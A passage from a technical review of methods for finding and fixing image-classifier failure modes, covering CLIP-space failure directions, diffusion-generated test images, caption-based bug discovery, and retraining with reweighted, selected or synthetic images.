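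where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate, $x_t$ is a compressed version of the image at noise level $t$, and $\phi(y)$ is the CLIP embedding of a similar image $y$. Once the model is trained, a user can skip the database and supply an embedding directly. This can even be a caption's embedding, although the model trained only on images. Blattmann and colleagues found that it handled unfamiliar and fictional subjects better when they gave it the caption's embedding alone than when they gave it the nearest database images. Jain and colleagues put the rotated vector in the caption's place.

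This required a new SVM. The generator uses a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 numbers instead of 512, so the old direction would not have worked. They also left out the whitening step, because a direction fitted to rescaled embeddings can't be combined directly with the ordinary caption embeddings the generator takes as input.

A remaining mismatch is that the starting point is a text embedding, while the failure direction and the generator are both based on image embeddings, which occupy a separate region of CLIP's space. *KNN-Diffusion* (2022), which describes a similar generator, reports that CLIP embeddings alone don't accurately bridge this gap, so it gives the generator the embeddings of the nearest images along with the caption's. Starting from the embedding of a real cat photograph would also avoid the problem.

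### Accuracy on the decoded images

Jain and colleagues tested the decoded images on the ResNet-18 they had trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10. They generated 100 images per class and varied the rotation fraction. For cats, rotating towards the hard end produced white cats on grass. This matched the caption the SVM had ranked hardest, although they had not given the generator the words "white" or "grass".

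They also generated neutral images from the unrotated reference captions. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was lowest on the hard images, higher on the neutral ones, and highest on the easy ones. They plotted the accuracies at different fractions but reported only this ordering in the text.

The result is convincing because the easy images were easier to classify than the neutral ones, so the direction of the turn mattered and not only its size. Turning an embedding away from the reference caption could make any picture stranger and therefore harder to classify, but that effect alone would have made the easy images harder than the neutral ones too. Comparing against the neutral images also helps to account for the difference between generated pictures and CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, because all three sets share that difference.

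With 1,000 images in a set and an accuracy near 80%, chance typically shifts the average accuracy by about 1.3 points and the accuracy for a single class by about 4. The experiment is therefore better evidence about directions in general than about the direction for cats. It also counts every image generated for "cat" as a cat, and whether those images do show cats needs a separate check.

### Newer generators that accept CLIP embeddings

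In 2022, the generators that worked in CLIP's shared space were either closed, like OpenAI's DALL-E 2, or trained on less data. Open alternatives now exist, but nobody seems to have repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with them.

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) came close to turning a direction into hard images. It used Stable Diffusion unCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts CLIP image embeddings, and its base classifier was a linear layer on top of CLIP. The method collected the validation images with the highest loss in each class, then adjusted the embeddings of some training images so that a classifier trained on the adjusted embeddings would do better on those hard images. It then decoded the embeddings from before and after the adjustment into images.

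In the Waterbirds pictures, waterbirds moved from water to land and landbirds moved from land to water. In the face pictures, some blond women became blond men. These combinations were rare in training, so the generator revealed the failure modes. However, Yazdan Parast and colleagues present the pictures only as examples and don't report how accurately the classifier labelled them. They also adjusted each embedding separately instead of using one direction per class. Repeating the SVM experiment with this generator would mean refitting the SVM in the space of its CLIP model, which is even larger.

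Bender and colleagues' method edits an existing photograph, and their released software downloads ready-made generators for natural images. The method first computes the noise from which the generator would reproduce the photograph, given the photograph's own embedding. It then runs the generator with the same noise and a changed embedding. The noise preserves much of the pose and layout, so comparing the images before and after can show what the change in the embedding does. They change the embedding along directions from a large dictionary of visual concepts, but a failure direction could be used instead.

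Their results show that scores computed in embedding space can be unreliable. They trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, with a planted link between fireboats and water jets. A linear approximation of the classifier predicted that moving embeddings along the water-jet direction would change the label 444 times. The real classifier changed its label on 109 of the decoded images, and in 92 of those a new CLIP embedding confirmed that the image had changed in the intended way. For another direction, named "hertfordshire" by an automatic method, the numbers fell from 309 to 4.

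The same check would work for failure directions. After generating an image, one can embed it with CLIP and compute its decision value to see whether it has moved towards the hard end. This would be especially useful for varied datasets. Bender and colleagues found that many edits to ImageNet images rebuilt the whole scene. For example, strengthening the concept "tracks" in photographs of railway cars often left a track with no car. They suspect that faces are easier to edit because they all look broadly alike, while an ImageNet class covers many kinds of scene, but they haven't tested this.

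A special generator may not be necessary. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) steers a diffusion model during generation so that the picture's CLIP features match a chosen vector. When the targets were the features of real photographs, the average squared distance to the target was 0.06 to 0.09 for the generated pictures, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for the nearest other photographs. Those targets were attainable because each came from an actual picture, but there may be no picture that matches a rotated caption embedding as closely.

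### Captions or decoded directions?

A developer can read a caption and edit it before generating images. If white cats on grass are hard to classify, testing the classifier on generated images of white cats indoors and black cats on grass can help show whether the fur, the grass or the combination is responsible. The SVM's scores can't distinguish between these causes.

But the generator fills in whatever the caption leaves out. If the classifier fails on curled-up cats and no caption mentions the pose, the generator will probably draw cats in more typical poses, which the classifier may get right. CLIP also handles negation badly, so a generator that relies on CLIP's text encoder may draw a beard when given the prompt "a photo of a man who has no beard".

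Decoding the direction requires no vocabulary, so it could reveal the curled-up pose. But decoding also brings in everything else that helped the SVM predict errors, including features that nobody has named. Bender and colleagues describe this problem for a hair-colour classifier that had learned to rely on correlated attributes. Moving perpendicular to its decision boundary changed hair colour, gender and make-up together. That boundary separated hair colours rather than correct and incorrect predictions, but a failure direction can mix attributes in the same way. For old faces, the hard images might show women with long hair and lipstick, and the developer would have no simple way to remove only the lipstick.

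*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) adds a new "word" to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary by learning a text embedding from the images that a classifier assigns to a class. One could instead learn the word from the images with the lowest decision values, then combine it with ordinary words in a prompt, for example to generate a cat of that kind on a sofa. This would work with a generator that accepts only text and wouldn't require a list of candidate captions, but someone would still have to look at the images to work out what the word means.

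## Can image generation find failures without a direction, and are they real?

A failure direction comes from errors on validation images, so it can't reveal a failure that none of those images show. A developer can instead start by generating many pictures of a class, then run the base classifier on them and look for a pattern in the errors. This requires neither validation images nor an SVM. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) tried it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*.

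### From a label to a caption and back

The method has five steps:

1. Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, generates images from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The researchers record how often the classifier gets these images wrong.
2. They group the misclassified images by the wrong label the classifier gave, then by how similar the images are.
3. Flamingo, a model that describes images, captions each group. It has to continue the original prompt, so every caption still names the true class. It adds short sentences such as "it is on a yellow flower".
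4. Imagen generates new images from the caption, and the researchers measure the error rate again.
5. They shorten the caption by testing each added sentence separately and then dropping adjectives.

For a class $y$ and a classifier $f$, a caption $z$ describes a failure if

$$P\bigl(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\bigr) > P\bigl(f(x)\neq y \mid y\bigr)$$

The left side is the error rate on images generated from the caption, and the right side is the error rate on those generated from the plain prompt. Step 4 uses new images because the caption came from images the classifier had already misclassified.

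Wiles and colleagues counted an answer as an error only if the classifier's top three labels included neither the true class nor a close relative of it, so calling a crayfish a lobster was not an error. They picked three classes at random and chose one wrong label for each by hand.

| Class | Added words | All errors | One wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
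| Fly | "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

The classifier was about 500 times as likely to call a fly a bee when the prompt put it on a flower, and about 3,700 times as likely to call a crayfish a chainlink fence when the prompt put it in a net. These ratios are large mainly because the mistakes were extremely rare to begin with. The researchers had to generate 9.1 million images of Persian cats to find 20 that the classifier labelled as snow leopards. Even with a green background, it made that mistake on only 32 images in a million.

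Generated images were also much easier to classify than real ones. On ImageNet's test images, the classifier got 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish wrong. A generated crayfish in a net was easier to classify than an average real photograph of a crayfish. Imagen seems to draw typical, clearly visible examples unless the prompt specifies something else. The method can show that one kind of image is harder than another, but its error rates are poor estimates of how often the classifier will fail in use.

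### Do the failures appear in other images?

Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with two other generators, using 30 images per prompt. With DALL·E 2, the classifier labelled none of the plain flies as bees but nine of the flies on flowers, a difference that chance would produce about once in 500 experiments. It labelled none of the plain crayfish as chainlink fences but four of those in nets. With Stable Diffusion, errors rose from one to two for flies and from four to 16 for crayfish.

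They then collected 30 photographs per search from Google Images. Adding "on flower" to the search raised the number of flies labelled as bees from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish labelled as fences from zero to four. Either difference could be due to chance.

The researchers ran a larger, more convincing check on 36 more pairs of a true class and a wrong label for which they had found captions. They downloaded the first 100 search results for each plain and extended description and ran five ResNet-50s on these photographs. For six pairs, the classifiers made the mistake on the results for the plain description, and in all six they made it more often on the results for the extended description. For the other 30, no classifier made the mistake with either description. The check neither confirms nor rules out those 30, because a mistake that a classifier makes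 on 1% of images has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

One of the six confirmed failures was labelling robins as hummingbirds:

| | Robins in general | Flying robins |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 0.0032% | 7.35% |
| Web photographs | 1.10% | 10.31% |

The error rates for flying robins are similar in generated images and photographs, so the generated images gave a good idea of how hard these birds are to classify. But the error rate rose more than 2,000-fold in the generated images and only about ninefold in the photographs. A search for "robin" probably returns some birds in flight and other difficult pictures, whereas Imagen rarely generates them unless the prompt specifies them.

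The checks with other generators don't rule out the possibility that the images show bees instead of flies. If bees appear on flowers more often than flies do in captioned photographs, a generator might draw a bee when prompted for a fly on a flower, and the label "bee" would then be correct. DALL·E 2 was trained on similar pictures and could make the same mistake. Testing the classifier on real photographs of flies is the best way to rule this out, but only two of those photographs produced the error.

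### Generating a dataset's own classes

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) starts with a change that the developer wants to test, such as a new background. To test whether an ImageNet classifier could recognise plates in grass, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The classifier got only 2% of the resulting images right. Two of the researchers, Saachi Jain and Aleksander Madry, had also worked on failure directions.

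But the plates had changed too. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. To separate the effect of the grass from that of the empty plates, the researchers needed a generator that drew plates as they appear in ImageNet.

They used a technique called Textual Inversion, which adds a new word to the generator's vocabulary. The word $S_c$ stands for class $c$ as it looks in the dataset, and the generator represents it by a vector $v_c$. The researchers find this vector by minimising the error that the generator makes when it estimates the noise in training images of that class:

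$$v_c = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\bigl(x_t,\, t,\, p(v)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a training image of class $c$ at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of that noise. $p(v)$ is a prompt such as "a photo of a $S_c$", where $v$ is the vector for the new word $S_c$. The generator's weights stay fixed, so training can reduce the error only by finding a vector that shifts the generator's estimates toward images like those in the class. After 3,000 steps, the word can be used in ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a $S_{\text{plate}}$ in the grass". Vendrow and colleagues learned one word for each of ImageNet's thousand classes.

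With these words, the classifier's accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates, 75% on plates in grass and 6% on empty plates, so the missing food mattered far more than the grass. The researchers also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and the classifier's answers supported the same conclusion. They showed individual photographs with the predicted labels, which confirms the cause but doesn't measure accuracy on real plates.

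So the original 2% mostly reflected a real failure, but the description of that failure was wrong. A developer who believed the description would have collected photographs of picnics, which often show plates with food on them, and the classifier would probably have kept failing on empty plates.

The researchers also compared their generated images with pictures from the Bing search engine and from LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images. They asked crowdworkers which images showed the named class and which showed the requested change, such as snow or night. The generated images showed each more often than Bing's did. LAION's images showed the change about as often as the generated ones but were more likely to lack the named class, perhaps because unusual combinations are rare on the web.

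The learned words reproduce the dataset's objects as it usually shows them, so a word learned from plates of food will rarely produce an empty plate unless the prompt asks for one. Plain Stable Diffusion exposed the failure on empty plates by accident, because its plates differed from ImageNet's. Learned words are therefore better for testing suspected causes of failure than for finding new ones.

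### Searching by optimisation

Generating images at random is a slow way to find errors when they are rare. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a method that searches directly for an image the classifier gets wrong. HyNeA attaches a second network, called a hypernetwork, to a diffusion model. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of parts of the diffusion model, and its output is added to the original's at each layer. The connections between the two start with a weight of zero, so at first the hypernetwork changes nothing.

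The diffusion model generates an image $A$ from noise, and the researchers choose a wrong label $t$. HyNeA then adjusts the hypernetwork, generates a new version $B$ and repeats this until the classifier changes its answer. Each adjustment reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert A - B\rVert_F + \text{CE}(\hat y, t)$$

The first term measures how much the pixels have changed. The second is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the classifier's output $\hat y$ puts more probability on the wrong label. HyNeA computes each adjustment by backpropagating the loss through the classifier and every denoising step, so it needs access to the classifier's weights.

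Weissl and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten classes. HyNeA produced the chosen wrong label every time, after an average of about 17 to 25 classifier runs per image. Mimicry, an older method that mixes the internal codes of two images, needed about 2,500 runs and succeeded 82% to 95% of the time.

The 100% success rate is better evidence about the search than about the classifiers. It can't be used to identify weak classes, because the search made every classifier fail on every class it tried. In this respect the search resembles an adversarial attack, except that its changes to the picture are visible. It also finds only individual errors. To establish a failure mode, someone would still have to check whether many of the images share an attribute, perhaps by captioning them and generating more, as Wiles and colleagues did.

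Human raters also judged that 78.7% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 28.7% for Mimicry and 46.3% for GIFTbench, which searches by adding noise to a diffusion model's internal representation. About a fifth of HyNeA's apparent successes may therefore not be classifier errors. This estimate is rough, because 20 people rated only 20 of HyNeA's images between them and agreed only moderately with one another.

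Optimisation can also find hard questions instead of hard images. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that asks questions about 1,000 real photographs. They rewarded it for valid questions that differed from earlier ones and that the vision-language model under test answered incorrectly. In the main experiment, the tested model got 47.6% of the valid questions wrong, compared with 39.9% of those from the best method without reinforcement learning. The questions covered 126 distinct skills, such as detecting damage, compared with 109 for the best such baseline. When the researchers removed the rewards for variety, the error rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner mostly repeated a few kinds of question, which suggests that a search rewarded only for failures may keep finding the same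 ones.

### When the object is wrong or missing

A test image gets its label from the prompt. If the prompt is for a fly but the picture shows a bee, a classifier that answers "bee" is wrongly counted as failing. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of Imagen's pictures, ten for each of 200 classes, and found that 3.95% didn't show the right class. Most of those showed something closely related, so identifying them correctly wouldn't count as an error under the paper's lenient definition, but 1.45% of all the pictures showed something else. Porcupine was the only class that Imagen got wrong systematically.

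This rate is low for a generator but higher than the classifier's error rate on any of the three plain prompts. In principle, pictures of the wrong object could account for every error on the plain fly prompt. The generator can also make more mistakes when prompts are more detailed. For a prompt describing a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one picture showed the lemon but no salt shaker.

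Suppose a developer generates 100 images from a hard caption, and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong. Ten of the images lack the named object, and the classifier errs on all ten. The other 90 images then contain 20 errors, so the real error rate is 20/90, or about 22%. In general,

$$e = \frac{m - q\,e_q}{1-q}$$

where $m$ is the measured error rate, $q$ is the share of images without the object, and $e_q$ is the error rate on those images. Here, (0.30 − 0.10 × 1)/0.90 = 0.22. A third of the apparent errors belong to the generator, but most of the measured error rate remains.

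The correction also changes the comparison with a neutral prompt. If the neutral prompt's measured error rate is 12%, and 2% of its images lack the object, its corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 10%. The gap between the hard caption and the neutral prompt then shrinks from 18 points to 12. If the object were missing equally often from both prompts' images, and the classifier erred on all the images without it, the correction would slightly widen the gap instead.

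The developer has to find $q$ by looking at images. If a random sample of 100 contains ten without the object, the true share is plausibly between about 5% and 17%, which puts the corrected error rate between about 15% and 26%. It is more efficient to inspect all the images the classifier got wrong, mixed with some it got right so that the person judging them can't tell which are which. In the example, this would identify the ten false errors. Even if five of the correctly classified images also lacked the object, the corrected rate would only rise from 22% to 24%.

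How often a generator follows its prompt depends on what the prompt asks for. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of mistake, and had people judge the images. The best model, Flux, followed 51% of the prompts, and the worst, Stable Diffusion XL, followed 21%. The table gives the share of correct images for some of the categories most relevant to testing a classifier.

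| What the prompt specified | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which object has which colour | 93% | 97% |
| How subject and background relate | 86% | 38% |
| Which object has which texture | 43% | 63% |
| Where objects are relative to each other | 50% | 23% |
| What is absent | 25% | 46% |
| An exact number of objects | 0% | 0% |

Hayes and colleagues wrote these prompts to cause mistakes, so models should do better on ordinary ones. Their colour prompts included a red sheep driving a white car, which is harder to draw than a white cat on grass. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones probably do better. The differences between categories are still useful, since a generated image is much more likely to match a caption about colour than one about position or absence.

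Automatic checks of whether an image follows its prompt are of limited help. *FineGRAIN* uses a language model to write questions about each image, a vision-language model to answer them, and the same language model to compare the answers with the prompt. On prompts that some generators had followed and others hadn't, its result matched the human judgment 67.4% of the time. Newer models might be more accurate.

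Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to filter out images whose embeddings were too far from the class name or from the description of the requested change. According to the crowdworkers, the remaining images were better. However, a fifth of real ImageNet photographs would fail the threshold for the class name. Some of those photographs presumably show the object partly hidden or from an unusual angle, and a search for failures should include such cases. The filter can therefore remove genuine failures along with images of the wrong object. The pass rate also varied greatly between prompts. It was 80% for images of objects in grass, but only 30% when those images also had to include a person.

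Testing the images on a second classifier doesn't show that the failures are real either. Wiles and colleagues generated 12,332 images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. This suggests that the errors weren't quirks of one training run. But an image that lacks the named object should count as an error for every competent classifier, so the second classifier would fail on such images at least as often as on real failures.

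### Unnatural images

A generated image can show the right object and still look unlike a real photograph, for example because an animal has an extra leg or two objects merge. On *FineGRAIN*'s anatomy prompts, Flux produced a correct image 53% of the time, and the other four models 7% to 33% of the time. The vision-language models used as judges often missed distorted bodies and sometimes described them as optical illusions.

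If a classifier mislabels an image of a dog with five legs, the error reveals a difference from human vision, because a person would still recognise the dog. But the error has little bearing on how the classifier will perform on photographs, so a developer who wants to measure that should leave such images out.

Optimisation makes this problem worse because damaging the image is one way to make the classifier fail. In tests with driving scenes, Weissl and colleagues found that GIFTbench mostly degraded the whole picture until the object detector stopped working reliably, while HyNeA's changes were more localised. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave HyNeA's ImageNet pictures an average of 0.75 for realism, compared with 0.44 for GIFTbench and 0.39 for Mimicry. HyNeA's score depended on its settings. With larger adjustments, it found an error sooner but produced worse pictures.

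Comparing with neutral images from the same generator controls for some image flaws, but not for those that arise because the hard caption is difficult to draw. The generator is more likely to make mistakes drawing a cat climbing through a fence than a cat sitting on a floor, and the classifier may be reacting to the badly drawn fence. One can check this by having people rate the realism of both sets without knowing the classifier's answers, then comparing only images with similar ratings.

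### Styles outside the training data

Even a realistic generated image may differ from the classifier's training images in lighting, framing or the kind of object it shows. These differences can make generated images harder to classify than real ones, as with the empty plates, or easier, as with the crayfish. Vendrow and colleagues found other mismatches between ImageNet and images from Stable Diffusion, including the subspecies of wolf and the columns on arch bridges.

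Wiles and colleagues measured the overall difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and spread of a network's features across two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The distance from ImageNet's test images was 2.3 for ImageNet's training images, 48.3 and 53.9 for two sets of generated failures, and 56.6 for ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers find hard. The generated failures were far from ordinary ImageNet images, but no further than these hard photographs. Part of that distance must come from selection, since both the generated sets and ImageNet-A contain only images chosen to be hard.

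Whether a difference in style makes an error irrelevant depends on where the classifier will be used. Someone who plans to use an ImageNet classifier in a kitchen should care about errors on empty plates, however rare such plates are in ImageNet, but would be wrong to blame those errors on the grass. A wrong explanation is harder to notice than a wrong object, because each picture matches its prompt and shows a plate. You can detect it by comparing the neutral generated images with real images of the class. If the classifier does far worse on neutral generated plates than on real ones, something other than the requested change must be affecting it.

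### The generator's own biases

An image generator produces some kinds of picture too often and others almost never, so a classifier's error rate on generated images can greatly exaggerate the importance of a real weakness. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues found blue crayfish in 9 of the 100 generated images they inspected. Suppose a classifier gets half of all blue crayfish wrong and 1% of the others. Its error rate would be 0.09 × 50% + 0.91 × 1% = 5.4% on the generated images, but about 1.0% on real crayfish.

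A developer who knows what share of images each kind makes up in real use can correct for this by weighting each kind's error rate by that share, as in the example. But this requires labelling the generated images by kind, and the correction works only if someone has noticed that colour matters.

A search that starts from a generator's typical pictures can also miss failures in settings the generator rarely draws. The search for Persian cats that the classifier mistakes for snow leopards found the green background but missed snow. When the researchers added snow to the prompt, the classifier's total error rate rose to 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for the green background. Imagen probably drew so few cats in snow from the plain prompt that the search had no such failures to caption. A developer can widen the search by asking a language model for unusual settings, or by starting with captions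 of real photographs that classifiers find hard. Wiles and colleagues did the latter with ImageNet-A to build their larger sets of failures.

### A benchmark that people checked

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid both problems by generating images for every combination and having people check the results. It combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, prompted Stable Diffusion with each combination, and kept only images that four classifiers all got wrong. Graduate students and then 679 crowdworkers checked that the remaining images showed the named object, or at least something that could serve the same purpose. This left 4,835 images.

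The human check was essential because selecting images that classifiers get wrong also raises the share of images that the generator got wrong. Before the selection, CLIP was about 94% to 96% accurate on the generated images. If 2% of those images had lacked the named object and CLIP had failed on all of them, they would have made up at least a third of its errors.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
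|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.8% | 64.8% |

The last two models answer questions about images. They only had to choose between the true class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely, so guessing would score 50%. The wrong option was at least plausible, which matters because *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports that weak alternatives inflate such models' scores. It also finds that errors in ImageNet's labels lower their scores, with gains of up to 10.8% after relabelling, so real photographs can be mislabelled too.

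All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no published scores for current ones, which may do much better. The benchmark can't measure how often any model fails on ordinary generated images, because it includes only images that all four classifiers got wrong. Zhang, Pan and colleagues applied the same selection to real ImageNet photographs, and CLIP's accuracy on the selected photographs was 11.1%, compared with 21.9% on ImageNet-D. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the selection rather than from the use of generated images.

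The full pool of images would be more useful than the published benchmark for finding failure modes. Each image in the pool has a known object and a known background, texture or material, so a developer could compare the classifier's accuracy on benches in swimming pools and benches elsewhere. The published benchmark includes a bench in a swimming pool that CLIP labels as swimming trunks, but without the benches that CLIP got right, a developer can't tell whether swimming pools make benches harder to recognise.

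## Does training on hard images repair the classifier?

Jain and colleagues tried giving flagged training images more weight, adding real images with low decision values, and adding images generated from the hard caption. Each repair improved performance on the hard subpopulations, but the numerical gains the paper reported were small.

### Giving flagged images more weight

A network learns by reducing the sum of its losses over the training images. For the faces, Jain and colleagues retrained the classifier with a modified sum:

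$$\mathcal{L}' = \sum_{i} k_i\,\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training image $i$, and $k_i$ is 2 if the SVM gives the image a negative decision value and 1 otherwise. A comparison method uses the dataset's gender labels to double the weight of every image of an old woman or a young man. The table shows accuracy on real test images, averaged over five training runs.

| Group | Original | SVM's flagged images doubled | True minority images doubled |
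|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| All test images | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

The SVM's flags worked almost as well as the true labels and lowered accuracy on old men less. The gains of 2.2 and 2.6 points are larger than variation between runs would explain. But accuracy on old women was 36.2 points below accuracy on old men before the repair and 33.3 points below after it, so most of the gap remained.

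Using the true labels to choose the images did little better, so the weak result is due to the reweighting, not the SVM's choices. Among the women in the training set, young faces outnumber old ones four to one. Doubling the weight of the old women reduces this to two to one, so "young" is still the better guess when a woman's face gives no clue to her age. A weight of four would remove the imbalance, but even that might not be enough, because the classifier fits nearly all of its training images. Once it has memorised an old woman's photograph, the loss on it is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by any moderate number changes little.

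Other repairs have improved accuracy more on similar face images. Deleting images from the majority groups to balance the data raised accuracy on the worst group by about 12 points, and the data-attribution method D3M raised it by about 19 points.

Jain and colleagues also doubled the weight of flagged digits in Colored MNIST, where the tint is a misleading clue to the label. This raised test accuracy, and the gain was larger when the planted link between tint and label was stronger. This makes sense because a classifier that relies heavily on tint can improve more from examples that break that link.

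### Adding real images with low decision values

Reweighting only uses images already in the training set. If a developer has a pool of unused images but can add only some of them, the developer can use the SVM to choose which ones.

Jain and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. They used 40% of the original training images for training, 20% for validation and the remaining 40% as the pool. In each of the 20 classes, they removed three-quarters of one subclass from the training set, which left about 50 images of it instead of 200. After training, they added 100 images per class from the pool and retrained.

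| Images added | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| 100 per class at random | 71.2% |
| The 100 least confident per class | 71.6% |
| The 100 with the lowest decision values per class | 72.0% |

Two-thirds of the improvement came from adding more data of any kind. Using the SVM to choose the added images, rather than choosing them at random, raised accuracy by a further 0.8 percentage points, or about 80 more correct classifications per 10,000 test images.

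Accuracy on the depleted subclasses improved more when the SVM chose the training images than when they were chosen by confidence or at random. Jain and colleagues show this only in a plot, but the overall accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. The depleted subclasses make up a fifth of the test images, so if they accounted for the SVM's whole 0.8-point advantage over random choice, their own accuracy would be about 4 points higher.

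If the pool contained all five subclasses equally, 100 images chosen at random would include about 20 from the depleted subclass, bringing its total from 50 to 70. Choosing only images from that subclass would bring the total to 150. Choosing with the SVM gives a total somewhere between the two, because the SVM ranks images by how closely they resemble past errors, without subclass labels.

A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 added 100 images to the roughly 1,000 in each class. Over ten runs, the images the SVM chose again raised accuracy on the real test images closest to the hard caption more than the alternatives did. This is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-100 result, because CLIP determined both which images to add and which to test on.

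The pool must also have class labels, because each SVM applies to only one class. The method therefore reduces training time and storage more than it reduces labelling work.

### Adding generated images

When no suitable pool of images exists, a diffusion model can generate them. Jain and colleagues generated 1,000 images from CIFAR-10's hard captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, added them to the 10,000 real training images, and retrained only the classifier's last layer. The classifier could reweight its existing features but couldn't learn new ones.

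They tested the classifier on the real CIFAR-10 images closest to each hard caption. Training on the generated hard images raised accuracy on these real images more than training on the same number of neutral images generated from the reference captions. So specifying what was hard about the class helped, even though the training images were artificial.

However, overall accuracy fell from 79.1% before the repair to 77.8% after training on hard pictures. Training on neutral pictures lowered it to 78.4%, so about half of the loss came from adding generated pictures of any kind. The rest may have come from the captions, which describe unusual members of each class and could pull the classifier's boundaries away from typical members.

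Whether this is a good trade depends on how common the hard images are in use. If a repair raises accuracy by $g$ points on the hard subpopulation and lowers it by $l$ points elsewhere, average accuracy rises only if the hard subpopulation's share of the images is greater than

$$p = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If accuracy rises 5 points on hard images and falls 2 points on the rest, average accuracy improves only when hard images make up more than 2/7, or about 29%, of all images. A developer might still accept a lower average if errors on the hard images are especially harmful, as with the untreated collapsed lungs.

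### The control with easy captions

Jain and colleagues checked whether the improvement on white cats on grass depended on their being hard, since training on pictures from any caption might raise accuracy on real images that match it. They repeated the experiment with the easy captions, such as "a photo of a cat inside", and tested on the real images closest to those captions. This time, the specific pictures helped no more than the neutral ones did.

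The likely reason is that the training set already had enough images of cats indoors. The classifier got most of them right, so it had little to learn from another hundred. White cats on grass were either scarcer or easier to confuse with other animals, so the classifier could learn more from extra images of them.

The control therefore suggests that a match between caption and test images isn't sufficient. It doesn't rule out that the match contributes, because accuracy on the easy images started higher and had less room to rise. A stronger control would use a caption describing images that the classifier gets wrong equally often but that are unrelated to the failure direction.

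### Which failures can more images repair?

More hard images should help when the training set contains a misleading correlation or too few examples of some kind of image. Adding photographs of old women weakens the correlation between gender and age, and adding photographs of beavers gives the CIFAR-100 classifier more examples of an animal that is rare in its training set.

Some images are hard because they lack the information needed to classify them. If a photograph is so noisy that the fish in it is no longer recognisable, training on more photographs like it won't restore the missing information. Jain and colleagues make a similar argument about their noisy ImageNet images. They describe these as simply hard, neither a spurious correlation nor an under-represented subpopulation, and expect neither reweighting nor selection to help.

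They didn't test this, and their own dataset is a doubtful example. Noisy images were much rarer in the training set than in the test set, so they were under-represented. The noise was also light enough that the classifier still got many of them right. Training on more of these images might have taught it to ignore some of the noise. The argument is safer for images that people can't classify either.

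Wrong labels cause a worse problem. Suppose the validation and training sets both contain grey-haired people labelled "young". The base classifier classifies these people as "old" in validation, so the SVM learns to associate grey hair with errors in the class "young" and flags the mislabelled training images. Doubling their weight then reinforces the mistake. Someone should therefore check a sample of the flagged images before training on them, and correct the labels if they are wrong.

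### Generated images against real ones from the web

A developer who knows that white cats on grass are hard for the classifier could also search the web for photographs of them. Stable Diffusion was trained on such photographs, so Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* whether its images are more useful than the photographs.

They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. For each of five classification tasks, they built one training set by generating images of the classes and another by retrieving images from LAION-2B, either by searching captions for the class name or by CLIP similarity. They kept the 30% of each class's images with the highest CLIP similarity to the class name. Then they fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set and compared the results.

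Fine-tuning on retrieved images worked as well as or better than fine-tuning on the same number of generated images on every task. The largest difference was in recognising aircraft models. The researchers measured performance on each task by fitting a linear classifier to the fine-tuned model's features, using that task's own training images.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|
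| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated images | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated images | 70.7% |
| 139,000 retrieved images | 82.7% |

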